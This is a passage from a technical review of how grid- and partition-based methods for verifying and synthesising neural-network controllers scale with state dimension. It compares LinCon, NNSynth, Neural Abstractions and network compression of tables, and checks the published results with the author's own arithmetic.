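To compare the two kinds of controller, the researchers began with one cell and increased the number until the trained controller earned a required reward.

| Benchmark | n | Cells with constant actions | Cells with linear rules |
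|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

In theory, linear rules lower the growth rate. The error of a constant action shrinks in proportion to the cell width, while the error of a linear rule shrinks with its square. With n state dimensions, making the error 100 times smaller therefore takes 100^n times as many cells with constant actions but only 10^n times as many with linear rules. A linear controller should need roughly the square root of the number of cells that constant actions need. For the cart-pole, the square root of 254 is almost exactly 16. The other benchmarks needed even fewer cells than estimated this way, which suggests that their control tasks are nearly linear (author's own arithmetic).

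B2 supports this explanation. Tian and colleagues print all four of its rules, which differ so little that one rule might have worked almost as well. The coefficient of the first variable lies between −1.74 and −1.90 in every cell, and that of the second between −1.82 and −1.94.

These cells describe the controller, but a safety graph may need many more. In the cruise control example, the controller always brakes, so one cell is enough to describe it, but the safety proof needs more.

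LinCon passes the linear rules and the equations of motion to Flow*, an existing tool that computes reachable states over time, instead of building such a graph. The largest speed-up, 438-fold, was for a B5 controller with four layers of 200 neurons. LinCon took 3.3 seconds on its version of the controller, and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on the conventional one.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, the most of any example in this section. LinCon computed its reachable states for 15 time steps in 1,054 seconds, whereas Polar and Verisig 2.0 reached their two-hour limit after two steps. But LinCon used only one cell, so the controller is a single linear formula over the entire state space, and the result doesn't show that a partition can handle 12 dimensions.

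### Trying only the actions a network suggests

A program that designs a controller can also consider fewer actions. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) first trains a network to imitate an expert. The network gives an action for the centre of each cell, and the program computes transition probabilities only for this action and similar ones, then chooses the best of them. If the result isn't good enough, the program trains a new network to imitate the best controller so far, improves that network with the expert data and repeats the search.

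The baseline was AMYTISS, a tool for designing controllers for noisy systems. Both programs ran on a single processor core.

| Problem | n | Pairs of cell and action in the full model | AMYTISS | NNSynth | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 705,600 | 108 s | 49 s | 2 |
| Room temperatures | 5 | 3.4 million | 34,640 s | 319 s | 108 |
| Traffic | 5 | 125 million | 23,100 s | 368 s | 62 |

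The speed-ups above 50 and 100 therefore both come from systems with five state variables. The robot's model has 1,600 cells and 441 actions, and NNSynth tried 100 of those actions in each cell.

The temperature model is small despite its five dimensions. Its exact number of pairs, 3,429,216, equals 6^5 × 21^2. This suggests six intervals on each of five axes and 21 settings for each of two heaters, giving 7,776 cells and again 441 actions (author's own arithmetic).

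NNSynth keeps all the cells, so the factor m^n remains. Trying fewer actions can reduce the work here by a factor of at most 441, even if the network always suggests the right action. The saving can be much larger in systems with more control inputs, but there is none when an analyst checks a finished controller.

The accuracy guarantee is also weak at these cell widths. NNSynth computes probabilities from the centre of each cell. A theorem in the paper limits the resulting error in the probability of success to

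cell width × number of steps × volume of the state space × Lipschitz constant of the noise density

For the robot, the cells are 0.5 wide, the horizon is 16 steps and the volume is 400. With the printed noise level, the Lipschitz constant is about 0.15, so the limit on the error is about 475. Since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing here. The reported success rate of 96% describes the finite model, and the real loop could do worse. To lower the limit to 0.05, the two-dimensional grid would need about 145 billion cells (author's own arithmetic).

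### Pieces that follow the equations

Large regions can be enough if each has its own simple equations of motion. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) find such regions in *Neural Abstractions* by training a small ReLU network N to approximate the equations of a nonlinear system. Each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a polyhedron in which N is linear, so training determines the shape of the partition.

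The solver dReal then searches the whole region under study for a state at which N's error exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, training continues with this state and others nearby. If it proves that none exists, the simplified model consists of N plus a disturbance of up to that limit. Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this model, so a proof that the model is safe also holds for the original system.

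Abate and colleagues avoid ordinary grids because the tools that analyse such models rarely handle more than about a hundred regions.

A network with one hidden layer of h neurons divides an n-dimensional space into at most

C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n)

pieces, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the h neurons. For ten neurons, the limit is 56 pieces in two dimensions, 386 in four and 848 in six, and it never exceeds 1,024. A grid with ten intervals per axis has a million cells in six dimensions. To guarantee at most 100 pieces, the network can have up to 13 neurons in two dimensions but only six in six dimensions (author's own arithmetic).

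The equations determine whether so few pieces are accurate enough. In the mountain car's equations, only the gravity term, 0.0025 cos(3p), is nonlinear, and it depends only on position. Approximating it to within 0.0001 over the whole track takes ten linear pieces or 68 constant ones. The velocity axis needs no cuts, and neither would any further variables that enter the equations linearly, so adding them wouldn't increase the number of pieces (author's own calculation). If the equations curve in every direction, the number of pieces needed for a given accuracy again grows exponentially with dimension.

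Proving that N is accurate can also be a bottleneck. dReal searches by splitting boxes, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension. The method can therefore produce a small final model that still requires a large search to justify.

A neural dynamics model with ReLU neurons already has linear pieces, but there may be far too many to use each one as a cell. The five-dimensional model by Adams and colleagues has 100 neurons in each hidden layer, so the first layer alone can create up to 79 million pieces. Their method used about 15,000 cells (author's own arithmetic).

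### Replacing tables with networks

A program can also keep every cell but compress the data it stores about each one. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) replaces two large tables with neural networks, one table for the transitions and one for the finished controller's actions.

The double pendulum model by Weber and colleagues shows how much memory such a method could save. The model has five possible inputs and its optimized grid has 193 million cells, and storing the transitions took 134 GB. If a network with 100,000 weights could predict the box of next states for every cell and input, it would take 0.4 MB at four bytes per weight, about 335,000 times less.

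The predictions must not leave out a successor. One way to ensure this is to compare the network with the true box for every cell and input, find its largest error and enlarge every predicted box by that amount. This takes 965 million comparisons, and the larger boxes add spurious transitions. The program still has to search all the cells, so its running time grows as m^n even though the network stays small.

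The search also needs some memory for each cell. At one bit per cell, 134 GB would hold about 5,600 times as many cells as before, enough for 1.8 more dimensions at this resolution. At the original speed, a computation that took 73 minutes would take about 280 days (all figures for this example are the author's own arithmetic). Compression therefore helps when memory is a much tighter limit than computing time.

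If the equations are known, a program does not need a network to avoid storing transitions. Macoveiciuc's program recomputes them as needed, which also saves memory but takes more time. A network is useful if it is faster to evaluate than the original calculation.

The network in the finished controller has to return an acceptable action in every cell. If it fails in 1% of the 193 million cells, the program can store the correct actions for those cells separately. With four bytes for the cell's number and one for the action, this list takes about 10 MB, compared with 193 MB for the full table. That is 20 times less memory, or 200 times less if the network fails in only 0.1% of cells (author's own arithmetic). The controller then fits on a smaller chip but takes just as long to design.

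### Small starting sets

Critics can object that researchers choose benchmarks on which adaptive methods look good, and the small starting sets partly support this objection. For the cart-pole, Tian and colleagues list a starting angle between 0.02 and 0.021 and a value of exactly 0.02 for each of the other three variables, so the proof starts from a short line segment in a four-dimensional space.

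The quadrotor starts in a box 0.05 wide in six variables, with the other six fixed at zero. Covering a range of length 1 in each of the first six variables would take 20^6, or 64 million, boxes of that size. At 1,054 seconds per box, the computation would take more than 2,000 years, even with the other six variables still fixed at zero (author's own arithmetic).

One defense of these methods is that real safety questions also concern limited regions. A drone may always take off from the same pad, and an aircraft on final approach has a narrow range of speeds and angles. A proof for every combination of values would cover many states the machine never enters. The theory in the previous section supports this defense, since making the starting set a tenth as wide on every axis divides the minimum number of cells by 10^n.

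A proof that covers only a small starting region is useful only if the engineer can ensure that the machine starts there. Gusts, sensor errors and unusual loads widen that region, often in several variables at once. A proof over a short period also does not cover what happens afterwards, unless the reachable states return to a region that the proof already covers. The same argument then applies again, and the guarantee extends to unlimited time.

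The comparisons of BBReach and LinCon with other tools use one starting set per problem, so they don't show how much of the saving comes from the method and how much from the benchmark. Tests that keep the same loop and widen its starting set step by step would show this.
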